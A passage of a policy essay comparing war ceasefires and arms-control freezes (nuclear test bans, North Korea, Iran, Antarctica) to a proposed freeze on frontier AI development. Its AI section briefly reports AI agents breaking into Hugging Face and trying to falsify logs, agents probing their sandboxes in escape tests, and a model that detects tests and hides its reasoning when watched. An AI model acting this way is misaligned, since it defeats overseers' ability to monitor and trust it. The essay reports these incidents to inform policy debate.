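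Werner and Yuen (2005) studied much the same wars as Fortna but put less weight on the agreement's terms and more on how the war stopped. If outsiders stop a war before the two sides agree on their chances of winning, one side may still expect to gain by resuming it. As they predicted, ceasefires that followed outside pressure were significantly more likely to fail.

The civil-war data don't clearly confirm this. Sticher reports that it made no clear difference whether the UN or a major power had signed the ceasefire, which was used as a rough sign of outside pressure. But a signature is a poor measure of pressure, since an outside power may sign because it forced the deal or because it has promised to help keep it.

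Kyle Beardsley's *Agreement without Peace?* (2008) found that mediation made an international crisis less likely to recur at first, but that mediated crises tended to be more likely to recur in the long run. He attributes this to mediators' temporary influence. A mediator can offer aid or threaten sanctions until both sides prefer a deal to fighting, but once the mediator loses interest, one side may no longer prefer the deal.

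If Beardsley is right, a single hazard ratio is a misleading summary of mediation's effect because it averages an early benefit with a later harm, and a study with a short follow-up will make mediation look better than it is. Clayton and Sticher tested whether the hazard ratios in their own model changed over time and found no sign that they did.

Outsiders who force a ceasefire should therefore expect to stay, as NATO did in Bosnia.

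### Flexible terms

Negotiators who can't agree on everything often leave room for changes later. In *Does flexibility promote the implementation of civil war cease-fire agreements?*, Park (2023) tested whether this helps ceasefire agreements get implemented. Scholars of trade and international law have argued that flexibility helps, because a government that can temporarily relax a commitment in an emergency has less reason to abandon it. Park doubted that this applies to civil wars, because a rebel group that has handed in its weapons may not survive the first betrayal, while a country that loses from a broken trade rule can respond the next year.

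Park collected 50 ceasefire agreements written in English between 1989 and 2008. She counted up to five flexible features in each: a clause for amending one issue, a clause for amending the whole agreement, plans for further talks on details, plans for negotiations on new issues, and the absence of a statement that the agreement is binding. She dated a ceasefire's failure to the first day that the signatories' forces took part in violence, if someone other than the accusing side confirmed it.

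Each additional flexible feature raised the hazard by 32% measured from the date the parties signed, or by 46% measured from the date the ceasefire took effect. Only the second result is statistically strong. Among the ceasefires that the parties eventually broke, 31% had violence between the two dates, perhaps because armies were trying to improve their positions before the ceasefire began.

Park suggests that plans for later talks encourage the parties to fight for a better position before the talks begin. This would be a serious problem for anyone who wants a ceasefire to lead to negotiations, since 23 of the 50 agreements promised negotiations on issues they had not covered. But Park warns against assuming that flexible terms like these cause the renewed fighting. Parties usually plan more talks because they still disagree, and the disagreement could cause both the flexible terms and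 the fighting. Removing a clause about future talks would not resolve that disagreement.

Park's result may therefore overlap with Clayton and Sticher's. A ceasefire that leaves the political issues for later would usually count as flexible in Park's study and as a cessation of hostilities or a preliminary ceasefire in theirs. Both studies find that such ceasefires are less durable than those reached after the parties have agreed on more.

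### Why the results on peacekeepers and monitors differ

The studies seem to disagree about whether outsiders help a ceasefire last.

| Study | What counts as failure | Result for peacekeepers or enforcement | Result for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fortna, wars between states | A new war between the same two states | Peace lasts much longer | Treated as part of peacekeeping |
| Clayton and Sticher, civil wars | 25 deaths or a new ceasefire | No clear effect of having peacekeepers | Hazard roughly halves with compliance mechanisms |
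| Park, civil wars | The first confirmed violence | A promise of enforcement seems to help, but the result is uncertain | No clear effect |

Much of the disagreement between Fortna and Park comes from what each counts as failure. Peacekeepers can investigate a shooting and stop it from growing into a war, but they can't always prevent the first shot. A force that is good at containing shootings would look very effective by Fortna's measure and useless by Park's.

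Park also recorded whether the text of an agreement provided for enforcement or monitoring, not whether enforcers or monitors arrived. The parties broke 90% of the ceasefires that provided for a joint committee. Half of the broken ceasefires failed within 11 days, probably before many of the committees had met.

Small samples also make the results imprecise. Park's estimate for third-party enforcement barely changes when she accounts for flexible terms, although she reports that the effect disappears. When the clock starts at signing, a promise of enforcement goes with a 78% lower hazard before she includes flexibility and a 70% lower hazard afterwards. That change is enough for an already shaky result to miss the usual threshold for statistical significance, but it doesn't show that enforcement fails to work. Her finding on monitoring is just as imprecise. The true effect could be anything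 from a hazard about 55% lower to one about 65% higher, so her data can't rule out the halving that Clayton and Sticher found.

Their null result for peacekeepers is more informative, but it is still consistent with a hazard anywhere from roughly 30% lower to 55% higher. A 30% reduction would be worthwhile, though smaller than the large effect that Walter, Howard and Fortna describe. Timing may explain part of the gap. Much of the research in that review follows countries after a war has ended, while many of Clayton and Sticher's ceasefires came during one. Their model also adjusts for the type of ceasefire. If UN troops help mainly by making monitoring possible, the estimated effect of the monitoring clause will include some of the troops' benefit.

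The size of the force could explain some of the rest. A yes-or-no measure of peacekeeping counts a few dozen observers the same as 15,000 soldiers. When Sticher used the number of troops instead, larger forces did go with longer ceasefires.

### Whether strong terms appear only where peace is easy

Sceptics object that an agreement's terms may have no effect. Parties that want peace will accept monitors and buffer zones and parties that plan to attack will refuse them, so agreements with strong terms would last longer either way.

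An example with invented numbers shows how easily this could happen. Suppose committed parties have a 2% chance of breaking a ceasefire each month and uncommitted ones have a 10% chance, whether or not anyone is monitoring them. If 80% of monitored ceasefires and 30% of unmonitored ones are between committed parties, the average chance of collapse in the first month is 3.6% with monitoring and 7.6% without. The hazard ratio is 0.47, almost exactly what Clayton and Sticher found for preliminary ceasefires, even though monitoring has no effect in this example.

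The best answer to the sceptics is Fortna's finding that states usually put more effort into writing strong agreements when peace looks hardest to keep. If so, simply comparing ceasefires with and without strong terms would make those terms look less useful than they are, much as hospitals look dangerous because sick people go there. Clayton and Sticher found a hint of the same effect among definitive ceasefires, which ended sooner when their own text provided for monitoring. They suggest that parties write monitoring into a definitive ceasefire when they expect trouble, and otherwise leave it to the committee that oversees the whole peace agreement.

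This only partly answers the objection. Fortna could measure how bloody a war had been and how often two countries had fought, but not how much their leaders wanted peace when they signed. After a terrible war, leaders on both sides may be unusually determined to avoid another, and that determination could produce both the demilitarized zone and the long peace.

Sticher accepts much of the objection for civil wars. She argues that leaders who are using a ceasefire to gain a military advantage won't agree to monitoring, because it would make the advantage harder to get. Most accept it only once they are seriously seeking a settlement, so monitoring is partly a sign that the parties already mean to keep the ceasefire. Sticher thinks monitoring also helps in its own right. This is plausible, but her evidence is a single episode in Colombia and depends on her judgement of how events might have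 gone with monitors in place.

The objection is strongest for definitive ceasefires, which are mostly the result of a settlement. A mediator can't infer from their low hazard of failure what would happen if rebels were pressed to accept the same terms earlier. The rebels would probably refuse, as the FMLN did in El Salvador.

### Durability and settlement

In these studies, a ceasefire succeeds by lasting, whether or not the dispute is resolved. Korea's armistice has held for more than seventy years and the Cyprus ceasefire for more than fifty, so both count as great successes. Under Clayton and Sticher's main measure, a monitored truce that gives way to a peace agreement after six months has ended, just as it would have if one side had launched an offensive. A policy chosen only to make ceasefires last could therefore produce more frozen conflicts.

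Whether a ceasefire survives is also a poor guide to how the talks are going. Sticher contrasts Sudan, where a ceasefire helped revive negotiations, with Sri Lanka, where arguments over the ceasefire distracted the two sides from resuming talks.

In Sticher's theory, frozen conflicts come from ceasefires that outsiders impose and enforce, not from those the parties freely agree to and carry out themselves. She reasons that a party that dislikes the status quo won't willingly give up its ability to fight before it gets a settlement. If the talks stall, it will go back to war unless it has surrendered or outsiders prevent it.

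This helps explain Werner and Yuen's result. An imposed ceasefire tends to collapse if nobody enforces it, but with enough enforcement it may hold for decades without a settlement. Transnistria fits this pattern, because Russian forces decided the war and then stayed. A UN force could also make both a new war and a peace treaty less likely. Greig and Diehl's finding that peacekeeping is associated with fewer settlements between states would fit this, if it isn't a selection effect.

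Nagorno-Karabakh fits less well, because it stayed frozen for more than two decades without peacekeepers. Azerbaijan eventually went back to war, as Sticher would expect, but for many years it was too weak to do so. A conflict can stay frozen without anyone enforcing the ceasefire if the side that wants to resume fighting can't yet win.

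## What freezes on weapons programmes did to later treaties

Rival governments have sometimes frozen a weapons programme while they negotiated over it. These freezes are closer to a freeze on AI than ceasefires are, because they stop the development of a technology rather than killing. They save few lives immediately. Cheating is also harder to notice than in a ceasefire, because engineers can prepare a nuclear test in secret for months, whereas everyone at the front hears artillery. The pressure to agree comes from things like radioactive fallout, sanctions or the threat of an air strike, and a freeze could delay a treaty by removing that pressure.

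The table covers four cases, with two rows for nuclear testing. The Antarctic Treaty differs from the others because it froze territorial claims, though it also bans military bases and nuclear explosions.

| Freeze | What stopped | What continued | How others could check | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear test moratorium, 1958–61 | All test explosions by the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain | Weapons design and production | Each country's own instruments | Soviet tests in 1961, then a partial treaty in 1963 |
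| Partial Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | Tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water | Underground tests | Each country's own instruments | A comprehensive treaty in 1996 |
| Agreed Framework with North Korea, 1994 | Plutonium production at known sites | Missile development and secret work on uranium enrichment | International inspectors | Collapse in 2002 and a nuclear test in 2006 |
| Interim deal with Iran, 2013 | Uranium enrichment above 5% and most expansion of the programme | Enrichment up to 5% | International inspectors and a joint commission | A full agreement in 2015 |
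| Antarctic Treaty, Article IV, 1959 | New or larger territorial claims | Research, and existing claims on paper | Inspection of any station at any time | The freeze still holds, and the claims remain unresolved |

### The test moratorium of 1958 to 1961

The three nuclear powers of the 1950s tested their weapons mostly in the atmosphere, with 231 such tests between 1953 and 1958 (Burr and Montford, 2003, *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*). Fallout from an American test in 1954 reached the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died, and opposition to testing grew around the world. In August 1958 President Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year if the Soviet Union did the same. Talks on a comprehensive ban opened in Geneva on 31 October, after all three countries had hurried through a last round of tests.

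The talks stalled over verification. A small underground explosion can look like an earthquake on a seismograph, so the Western governments wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites. The Soviet government regarded this as spying. The two sides came fairly close to a deal in the spring of 1960, when they agreed on the outline of a treaty that would ban all tests except small underground ones, which would be subject to a temporary moratorium. They meant to settle the number of inspections and the length of the moratorium at a summit in Paris. But in May the Soviet Union shot down an American spy plane, and the summit collapsed.

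The original moratorium had formally lapsed at the end of 1959, but none of the three countries tested again until the Soviet Union resumed on 1 September 1961, during a crisis over Berlin. It carried out dozens of tests within two months, including the largest nuclear explosion in history.

In a televised address, *Nuclear Testing and Disarmament* (White House, 1962), President Kennedy said that the Soviet Union had secretly spent months preparing its tests and that the United States would never again offer a moratorium without inspections. He argued that Soviet leaders had no reason to sign an effective ban as long as they could get such a moratorium, because it stopped the West from testing while they prepared to test. The United States could not prepare in the same way, he said, because good scientists would not stay on standby for an experiment that might never take place.

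Secret preparation was a real weakness of the moratorium, although Kennedy was defending his own decision to resume atmospheric testing when he raised it. In Nagorno-Karabakh, too, one side used a freeze to strengthen its position. The Soviet Union also had more reason than the United States to break the moratorium. In 1958 a panel under the physicist Hans Bethe had advised Eisenhower that a ban would leave the United States ahead in nearly all classes of weapon. Khrushchev later wrote that inspectors would have discovered how weak his country was.

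Renewed testing didn't bring a comprehensive ban any closer, though. The two sides exploded more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962, while the Soviet Union became more opposed to inspections.

### The treaty of 1963 and the long wait for a full ban

The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 made Kennedy and Khrushchev keener to agree on a test ban. Kennedy eventually reduced his demand to seven inspections a year, while Khrushchev offered two or three. The National Academies' *Nuclear Test Bans* reports that some participants thought five was the obvious compromise, but neither leader felt politically secure enough to propose it. They also disagreed about how inspectors would work on site. In July 1963 the negotiators gave up on a comprehensive ban and took ten days to finish a treaty that still allowed underground tests, the only kind that seemed to require inspections.

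The National Academies chapter argues that this treaty reduced public pressure for a full ban, and that governments therefore made little serious effort to negotiate one for 14 years. Public concern did fall sharply. *From Activism to Apathy* (Boyer, 1984) reports that 64% of Americans named war, especially nuclear war, as the country's most urgent problem in 1959, but only 16% did in 1965. The Student Peace Union, whose conventions had attracted hundreds of delegates, disbanded after 25 turned up in the spring of 1964.

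These figures don't isolate the treaty's effect. The poll asked about war in general, and relations between Washington and Moscow had improved after the Cuban crisis. Boyer also points to enthusiasm for nuclear power and a strategic debate too technical for most people to follow. Peace Magazine's *How Disarmament Activists Saved the World from Nuclear War* adds that many campaigners were exhausted. Even so, the end of visible explosions and new fallout must have made nuclear weapons easier to ignore.

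The rival explanation is that governments wouldn't have agreed to a comprehensive ban anyway, because they disagreed about verification and their armed forces wanted to keep testing. The American Joint Chiefs of Staff supported the 1963 treaty only after Kennedy promised to continue underground testing and keep the weapons laboratories well funded. Over the next three decades, six countries carried out more than 1,500 underground tests, about one a week.

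Difficulties with verification can explain only part of the delay. *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales 1996) found that by the late 1960s seismologists could monitor underground tests as well as the United States had required in 1963, but talks on a comprehensive ban did not resume until October 1977. The military's interest in testing explains that gap better. That interest predates the treaty, as the Pentagon and the laboratories had opposed a ban throughout the 1950s.

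Strong public pressure had also failed to produce a comprehensive ban between 1958 and 1963, when fear of fallout was at its height. The negotiators who met from 1977 worked under much less public pressure and still drafted most of a treaty. They agreed on ten unmanned seismic stations in each superpower. They also planned to let the treaty expire after about three years, which allowed them to put off several disputes. This fits Fearon's finding that parties bargain less hard over a deal that will soon end. The talks slowed as President Carter gave priority to another arms treaty, and they stopped after Ronald Reagan won the 1980 election. His administration wanted to keep testing to develop new warheads.

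The 1963 treaty therefore probably delayed a comprehensive ban, but by much less than 33 years. Its effect was likely greatest in the late 1960s and early 1970s, when monitoring was good enough for a ban but few voters were demanding one. The later delay had more to do with the Cold War. After the Cold War ended, the United States held its last test in 1992, and governments negotiated the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty between 1994 and 1996. This time, a halt in testing by the largest nuclear powers led to a treaty. Johnson (2004), in *The 1996 Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty*, attributes the breakthrough to renewed public pressure and the political opening that the end of the Cold War created.

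The 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has never entered into force, because several countries whose ratification it requires, including the United States and China, have not ratified it. Yet North Korea is the only country known to have held a nuclear test between 1999 and 2025, so a halt without a binding treaty has lasted much longer than the one that began in 1958.

### North Korea and the reactors that never came

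North Korea's reactor at Yongbyon produced plutonium, which can fuel a nuclear bomb. In 1994, after an 18-month crisis during which the United States considered bombing the site, the two countries signed the Agreed Framework. North Korea would stop operating and building reactors of this type. In return, according to the Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-North Korean Agreed Framework at a Glance*, it would get two reactors less suited to making weapons and, until they were ready, 500,000 tons of fuel oil a year. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, monitored the freeze.

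The 1994 agreement with North Korea left the hardest steps until last. North Korea did not have to finish dismantling its old reactors until the new ones were complete, according to the text in the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Agreed Framework* (2021). The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S.-North Korea Nuclear Accord of October 1994* notes that the inspections to account for all of its nuclear material would also come later.

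The new reactors fell years behind schedule, and builders poured the first concrete only in August 2002. That October, American officials accused North Korea of a secret programme to enrich uranium, another route to a bomb. The consortium building the reactors suspended the oil shipments. North Korea then expelled the inspectors, restarted its old reactor and announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006.

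The delay partly fits the war-of-attrition model, in which each side holds out longer when waiting does it less harm. The freeze had removed the immediate danger for the United States, and North Korea received oil every year without dismantling anything. But mistrust explains the delay at least as well. North Korea's reactors were its best bargaining asset, and the United States did not want to deliver the main nuclear components before it knew how much plutonium North Korea had already made.

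The freeze still stopped plutonium production at Yongbyon for about eight years, and North Korea never finished two larger reactors it had been building. The freeze's main weakness was that weapons work could shift to a technology that inspectors at Yongbyon weren't monitoring. Nuclear testing had similarly shifted underground after 1963, although underground tests were legal.

### Iran and the sanctions that stayed

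On 24 November 2013 Iran reached an interim deal with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. Katzman and Kerr (2013), in *Interim Agreement on Iran's Nuclear Program*, explain that Iran agreed to freeze many parts of its nuclear programme for six months while the governments negotiated a long-term agreement. Iran could keep enriching uranium to 5%, which is enough for power stations but far below what a bomb normally needs. The governments extended the deal several times and reached the full agreement on 14 July 2015, about 20 months after the interim one.

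Most of the economic pressure on Iran continued during those 20 months. The White House (2013) promised only "limited, temporary, targeted, and reversible relief" and kept the main sanctions on oil, finance and banking. Iranian oil exports would stay at about 1 million barrels a day, according to Argus Media's *Iran deal grants banks relief from sanctions pressure* (2013), compared with about 2.5 million in early 2012. At $100 a barrel, roughly the price at the time, the missing exports were worth about $27 billion over six months. The American government valued the relief at about $7 billion.

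The other side also had reason to finish, because Iran kept its centrifuges and could expand enrichment again if the talks failed. The interim deal made it difficult to put off a final agreement, since it was due to expire after six months and already contained an outline of that agreement. The Arms Control Association notes that both sides took on additional commitments when they extended the talks in July and November 2014.

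The sanctions were already severe in 2012 but had not produced a deal by themselves. In June 2013 Iran elected a new president, Hassan Rouhani, who appointed a new negotiating team. IDSA's *Iran Nuclear Deal* notes that Iran slowed parts of its programme after he took office but before it signed anything. The interim deal may therefore partly reflect the fact that Iran already wanted an agreement, which is the same selection effect that makes ceasefires hard to study.

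The full agreement did not settle the dispute permanently. Its main limits on enrichment were due to expire after 10 to 15 years, so it was in some ways a longer freeze. The United States withdrew in 2018 under a new president and reimposed sanctions, and Iran began to exceed the limits the following year. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites.

### Antarctica and the claims that nobody settled

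By the 1950s seven countries claimed parts of Antarctica, and the claims of Argentina, Chile and Britain overlapped. In 1952 Argentine forces fired over the heads of a British party landing at Hope Bay. Twelve countries, including all the claimants and both superpowers, signed the Antarctic Treaty on 1 December 1959.

Article IV of the Antarctic Treaty leaves every country's legal position as it was, so no country gives up a claim or has to recognise another's. The Australian Antarctic Program's *Antarctic territorial claims* explains that while the treaty is in force, nothing a country does can strengthen or weaken a claim, and no country can make a new one. All stations must be open to inspection at all times, according to the Secretariat of the Antarctic Treaty (2023).

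This solves part of the problem that the freeze in Nagorno-Karabakh left unresolved. A claimant doesn't weaken its legal claim by waiting, so it has less reason to act before a rival builds more stations. The arrangement remained in force even in 1982, when Argentina and Britain fought over the Falkland Islands but not in Antarctica.

It also helps that there is currently little to fight over. Antarctica has no permanent population, mining there would be extremely expensive, and a later agreement has banned it since 1998. If mining became profitable and legal, the unresolved claims would matter much more.

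### When a freeze was good enough

Four cases chosen for their interest can't establish how often freezes lead to treaties. Even if they were a random sample and two had led to treaties, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 93%. The cases are more useful for showing what might affect whether a freeze leads to a treaty.

The clearest examples of a freeze that led to a treaty are the Iranian interim deal and the halt in nuclear testing in the early 1990s. In both cases the main governments already wanted an agreement. Eisenhower and Khrushchev seem to have wanted one in 1958 too, but they couldn't agree on how to verify compliance. Continued pressure probably helped with Iran, but it can't be essential to reaching a treaty, because the 1996 test ban came when the military need for testing had fallen and fallout was no longer a major public fear.

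The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, the Agreed Framework with North Korea and the Antarctic Treaty each replaced a fuller settlement for years or decades. This has done little harm in Antarctica, because the activity that continued was mostly research. The 1963 treaty is harder to judge. It spared people a great deal of fallout, but the superpowers went on developing new warheads through underground tests. The physicist Bernard Feld, whom Boyer quotes, called it an "ecological blessing" but "an arms-control disaster". The Agreed Framework was the least adequate substitute, because the work it failed to stop could still give North Korea a bomb.

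## What the evidence suggests about a freeze on frontier AI development

Rival AI developers have never agreed to a freeze or anything else resembling a ceasefire, though individual companies have stopped parts of their own work for a few weeks, and the American and Chinese governments have started to talk about AI accidents.

### Proposals and pauses up to December 2026

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* (2026) counted 1,134 signatories from firms including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing "automated AI development", in which AI systems do the work of AI researchers. The blogger Zvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, stresses that they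 wanted governments to prepare for a slowdown, not to begin one.

That same month, nearly 700 AI agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise and tried to falsify the logs, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, said he wanted a slowdown because of this incident and because AI had begun to speed up its own development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he proposed that companies admit permanent outside evaluators, that firms in democratic countries agree on limits, and that governments then try to coordinate with China.

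Amodei does not want a freeze. He wrote in September that pacing doesn't mean halting training, and in November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes something much closer to a freeze. A coalition led by the United States and China would restrict the scale of AI training and ban dangerous research until development could proceed safely. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for this does not yet exist. An earlier draft treaty, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), also proposed a worldwide moratorium, and borrowed from the treaties on nuclear proliferation and chemical weapons.

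The pauses so far have been much smaller. OpenAI stopped parts of its frontier work after the Hugging Face attack. It paused training of its most capable models again in September, after a research model gained limited internet access, and resumed on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Anthropic said in August that it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. Each company chose what to stop and when to restart, while its rivals carried on. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, explains that such pauses stay short because competitors can win a company's customers, investors and researchers every week it holds back. A freeze between rivals is meant to remove that disadvantage, so the company pauses are weak evidence of whether one would last.

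Diplomacy has moved slowly. After a summit in September, the United States and China announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, but that the agreement would not affect competition between the two countries (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Xi also called there for coordination on safety, while Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI (EconoTimes, 2026, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*).

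### Whether to stop first

The clearest argument for stopping first is in an opinion article, The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026). It treats a slowdown as a precondition for checks against secret development, independent tests for dangerous capabilities, and joint monitoring of incidents, all of which would take time to build. Binding rules and an international enforcement body would follow. Ukraine wants a similar order in its talks with Russia, with a ceasefire before a settlement.

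Critics think a halt would fail or backfire. Dossier's *A Faction of AI Leaders Want to Outsource American Sovereignty* argues that nobody could verify China's compliance, so an agreement would slow only the United States. Amodei objects that authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, that AI has great benefits, and that companies can build it safely. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi replies that the first objection applies to a pause by one side, and asks whether Amodei would support one that included everyone. The question is fair because Amodei's other two objections would still apply to a freeze that China joined.

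Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, are unsure whether pacing would do more good than harm. They recommend preparing for it by agreeing on danger thresholds and developing verification technology. They also recommend extending America's lead over China to gain time and bargaining power.

The brothers Jeremie and Edouard Harris, who advise the US government on AI risk, come closest to Luttwak's view of pressure. In Shapira's interview *"AI Chernobyl" Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, they predict that only a deadly AI disaster will get Trump and Xi to make a deal. Even then, they don't expect a treaty, because the US Senate would have to ratify it. But their argument is about what would start a freeze, while Luttwak's is about what happens to the pressure after a halt begins.

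People on both sides of this debate look to arms control for precedents rather than to ceasefires. The conclusions about AI below are therefore inferred from wars, and nobody can test them until rivals agree on a freeze.

The comparison also has a basic problem, which is that wars are fought over an issue separate from the fighting, such as who governs Korea, while in AI the race is most of the dispute. Under Scher and colleagues' plan, the halt would be the main content of the treaty. A freeze can delay a settlement only if the settlement includes more than the halt, such as permanent rules on what anyone may build, who checks, and when development can resume.

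### Whether a freeze would make a treaty less urgent

Unlike a ceasefire, which ends a loss, an AI freeze makes companies and governments give up revenue and possible advantages over their rivals. It also reduces the danger that might have driven them to negotiate. Whether the freeze makes a treaty more or less urgent for them depends on which change is larger, and on what the treaty would allow.

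The table applies the war-of-attrition formula from the Cyprus example, again with invented numbers and a stake of 60 for each side. Costs are yearly and relative to having a treaty.

| Situation | Danger, as leaders see it | Lost gains that a treaty would restore | Total yearly cost | Expected wait for a treaty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race continues | 5 | 0 | 5 | 6 years |
| Freeze with small lost gains | 1 | 2 | 3 | 10 years |
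| Freeze with large lost gains | 1 | 9 | 10 | 3 years |
| Freeze with large lost gains, but the treaty would keep the halt | 1 | 0 | 1 | 30 years |

The last row shows that lost revenue creates pressure for a treaty only if the treaty would let development resume. If the treaty would make the halt permanent, companies would lose the same revenue with or without it.

In the third row, a painful freeze produces a treaty twice as fast as the race does. But each year of that freeze is twice as painful as a year of racing (10 against 5), so both sides would be tempted to go back to the race instead of negotiating. The formula leaves this option out. In this simple model, a freeze that is less painful than racing delays a treaty, and both sides would rather leave any freeze painful enough to speed one up. Governments might accept a painful freeze for a short time if they expected a treaty soon,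 which is a reason to keep it short.

Rodriguez points out that people could keep using existing models during a halt, and that businesses have barely begun to exploit them. The loss from a freeze might therefore feel small in the first year and grow as businesses ran out of new uses for these models. Leaders are most likely to agree to a freeze just after something has frightened them, but their fear would probably fade over the same period, as fear seems to have done after the 1963 test ban.

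The reasoning behind the cost mechanism also applies to AI, but we can't infer from the war evidence whether a freeze would delay or speed up a final agreement. The halts in Cyprus and Korea made life easier for nearly everyone. A freeze that hurt the richest companies in the world might have a quite different effect.

### What people would stop learning

Battles reveal which army is stronger. New AI models and the accidents they cause reveal who is ahead and how dangerous the technology is. A freeze would reduce both kinds of information.

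The second kind has clearly affected politics. On ChinaTalk's podcast *ModelTalk*, the writer Jasmine Sun and her colleagues discussed why the Hugging Face attack got the public's attention when years of warnings about extinction had not. She thinks it did because the public was already angry about data centres. So the attack may not have persuaded people by itself, but it gave them a concrete example to cite. If there had been a freeze since 2025, this attack would presumably not have happened, and fewer people would now be asking for rules.

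A year without a serious incident during a freeze could also mislead people. Suppose leaders think there is a 50% chance that the next generation of AI is dangerous. Suppose also that in any year companies build and use it, the chance of a serious incident is 50% if it is dangerous and 10% if it isn't. If companies build and use it for a year without a serious incident, leaders should lower their estimate of the chance that it is dangerous to 36%. If a freeze keeps anyone from building it that year, they should leave their estimate at 50% because they have learned nothing about the new systems, though voters may well be reassured.

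Still, continuing to race for the sake of such lessons would be a mistake. In the disaster the Harris brothers imagine, 93 million people lose power for a month and two million die. Researchers can learn from AI systems that already exist, whereas nobody can learn from a war until it has been fought.

Amodei calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight", and OpenAI's September pause partly supports him. OpenAI set teams of AI agents to try to escape from their restricted environments, and the agents found flaws the company hadn't known about. Sticher makes a similar point about ceasefires.

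This research has limits. According to Rodriguez, safety testers found that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's most advanced released model, recognised about half the time that it was in a test. It also wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading. Good behaviour in a test is therefore weak evidence of good behaviour elsewhere. Amodei himself thinks a pause in 2023 would have been pointless because the models were too primitive, and studying them would have been like experimenting on bacteria to understand human psychology. In 2030, someone could make the same objection to lessons drawn from 2026 models during a freeze.

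The argument about relative strength applies only partly to AI. Model releases show roughly who is ahead, and without them each side might imagine that the other had a secret breakthrough. But both sides could want a treaty because they think the race is too dangerous, even if each expects to win it. Losing information about who is ahead is therefore less of an obstacle than it is in Slantchev's model of war.

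### Who would gain from a fixed ranking

A freeze would most obviously benefit the leading AI companies. If nobody could build a better model, Anthropic and OpenAI could keep selling the best ones without paying for the next generation. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Amodei was calling for a slower pace while Anthropic was winning and preparing to go public. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, quotes the Chinese newspaper Global Times, which described Amodei's proposal as an attempt to control AI through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies".

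A freeze would also create jobs and institutions that depended on it. Evaluators, inspectors and officials would gain authority they might not want to give up. Dossier predicts that the people who signed the July letter would staff the committees, since few others would have both the expertise and the inclination. Fist and colleagues are more sympathetic to regulation but warn against creating an apparatus that could concentrate power in a few companies.

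Even so, Transnistria is a poor model for an AI freeze. Its leaders controlled the customs posts and would have lost them in almost any settlement, whereas AI companies have strong reasons to want a freeze to end. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* puts Anthropic's expected stock-market value above two trillion dollars, and investors who pay that much are presumably counting on better models.

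The ranking wouldn't stay fixed either. A freeze on systems more capable than today's best would let everyone below that level catch up, so the leaders' advantage would shrink each year. A company that welcomed the freeze in its first year might be lobbying against it by the third. That would threaten the freeze, whereas those who benefited from the frozen conflicts King described helped to preserve them.

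King observes that the people running a temporary arrangement help decide how long it lasts, and this is the part of his argument that applies best to an AI freeze. They would have less influence over the freeze for their own benefit if the people who certify that development can resume were independent of the companies that profit from the current ranking. Paying evaluators in a way that doesn't depend on the freeze continuing would also help.

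### Chips, algorithms and trailing developers

An AI freeze could give the weaker side time to prepare for a new race, just as the ceasefire in Nagorno-Karabakh gave Azerbaijan time to prepare for a new war. Chip factories, data centres and research on better algorithms could all continue unless the agreement covered them.

The United States has about 75% of the world's AI computing capacity and China about 15%, according to The Korea Times. Suppose that during each year of a freeze China doubled its capacity and the United States increased its own by half (both rates are invented). After three years, the United States would have about twice China's capacity, down from five times. China would then have good reason to wait before accepting permanent terms, and the United States to refuse the freeze.

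America could instead be the side that gains from waiting. On 16 November the US Commerce Department further restricted Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. Bessent thinks China is "probably many years behind" in making its own, though he said so while defending the government's chip policy. According to VOA, Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, told a panel that China is still close enough to believe it can catch up, and that this complicates talks. Both governments could therefore expect time to favour them. Armenia's ministers made that mistake in 1998, and if both sides make it, they will find it very hard to agree on anything lasting.

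Better algorithms could undermine a freeze even if nobody bought another chip. Suppose the agreement capped the computing power used to train a model, and each year better algorithms tripled what developers could do with the same computing power. After three years, training a model within the cap would be equivalent to using 27 times the original limit. Scher and colleagues try to address this by proposing a ban on some research as well as on large training runs. Research is much harder to monitor than a building full of chips, since a small team can do some of it on paper.

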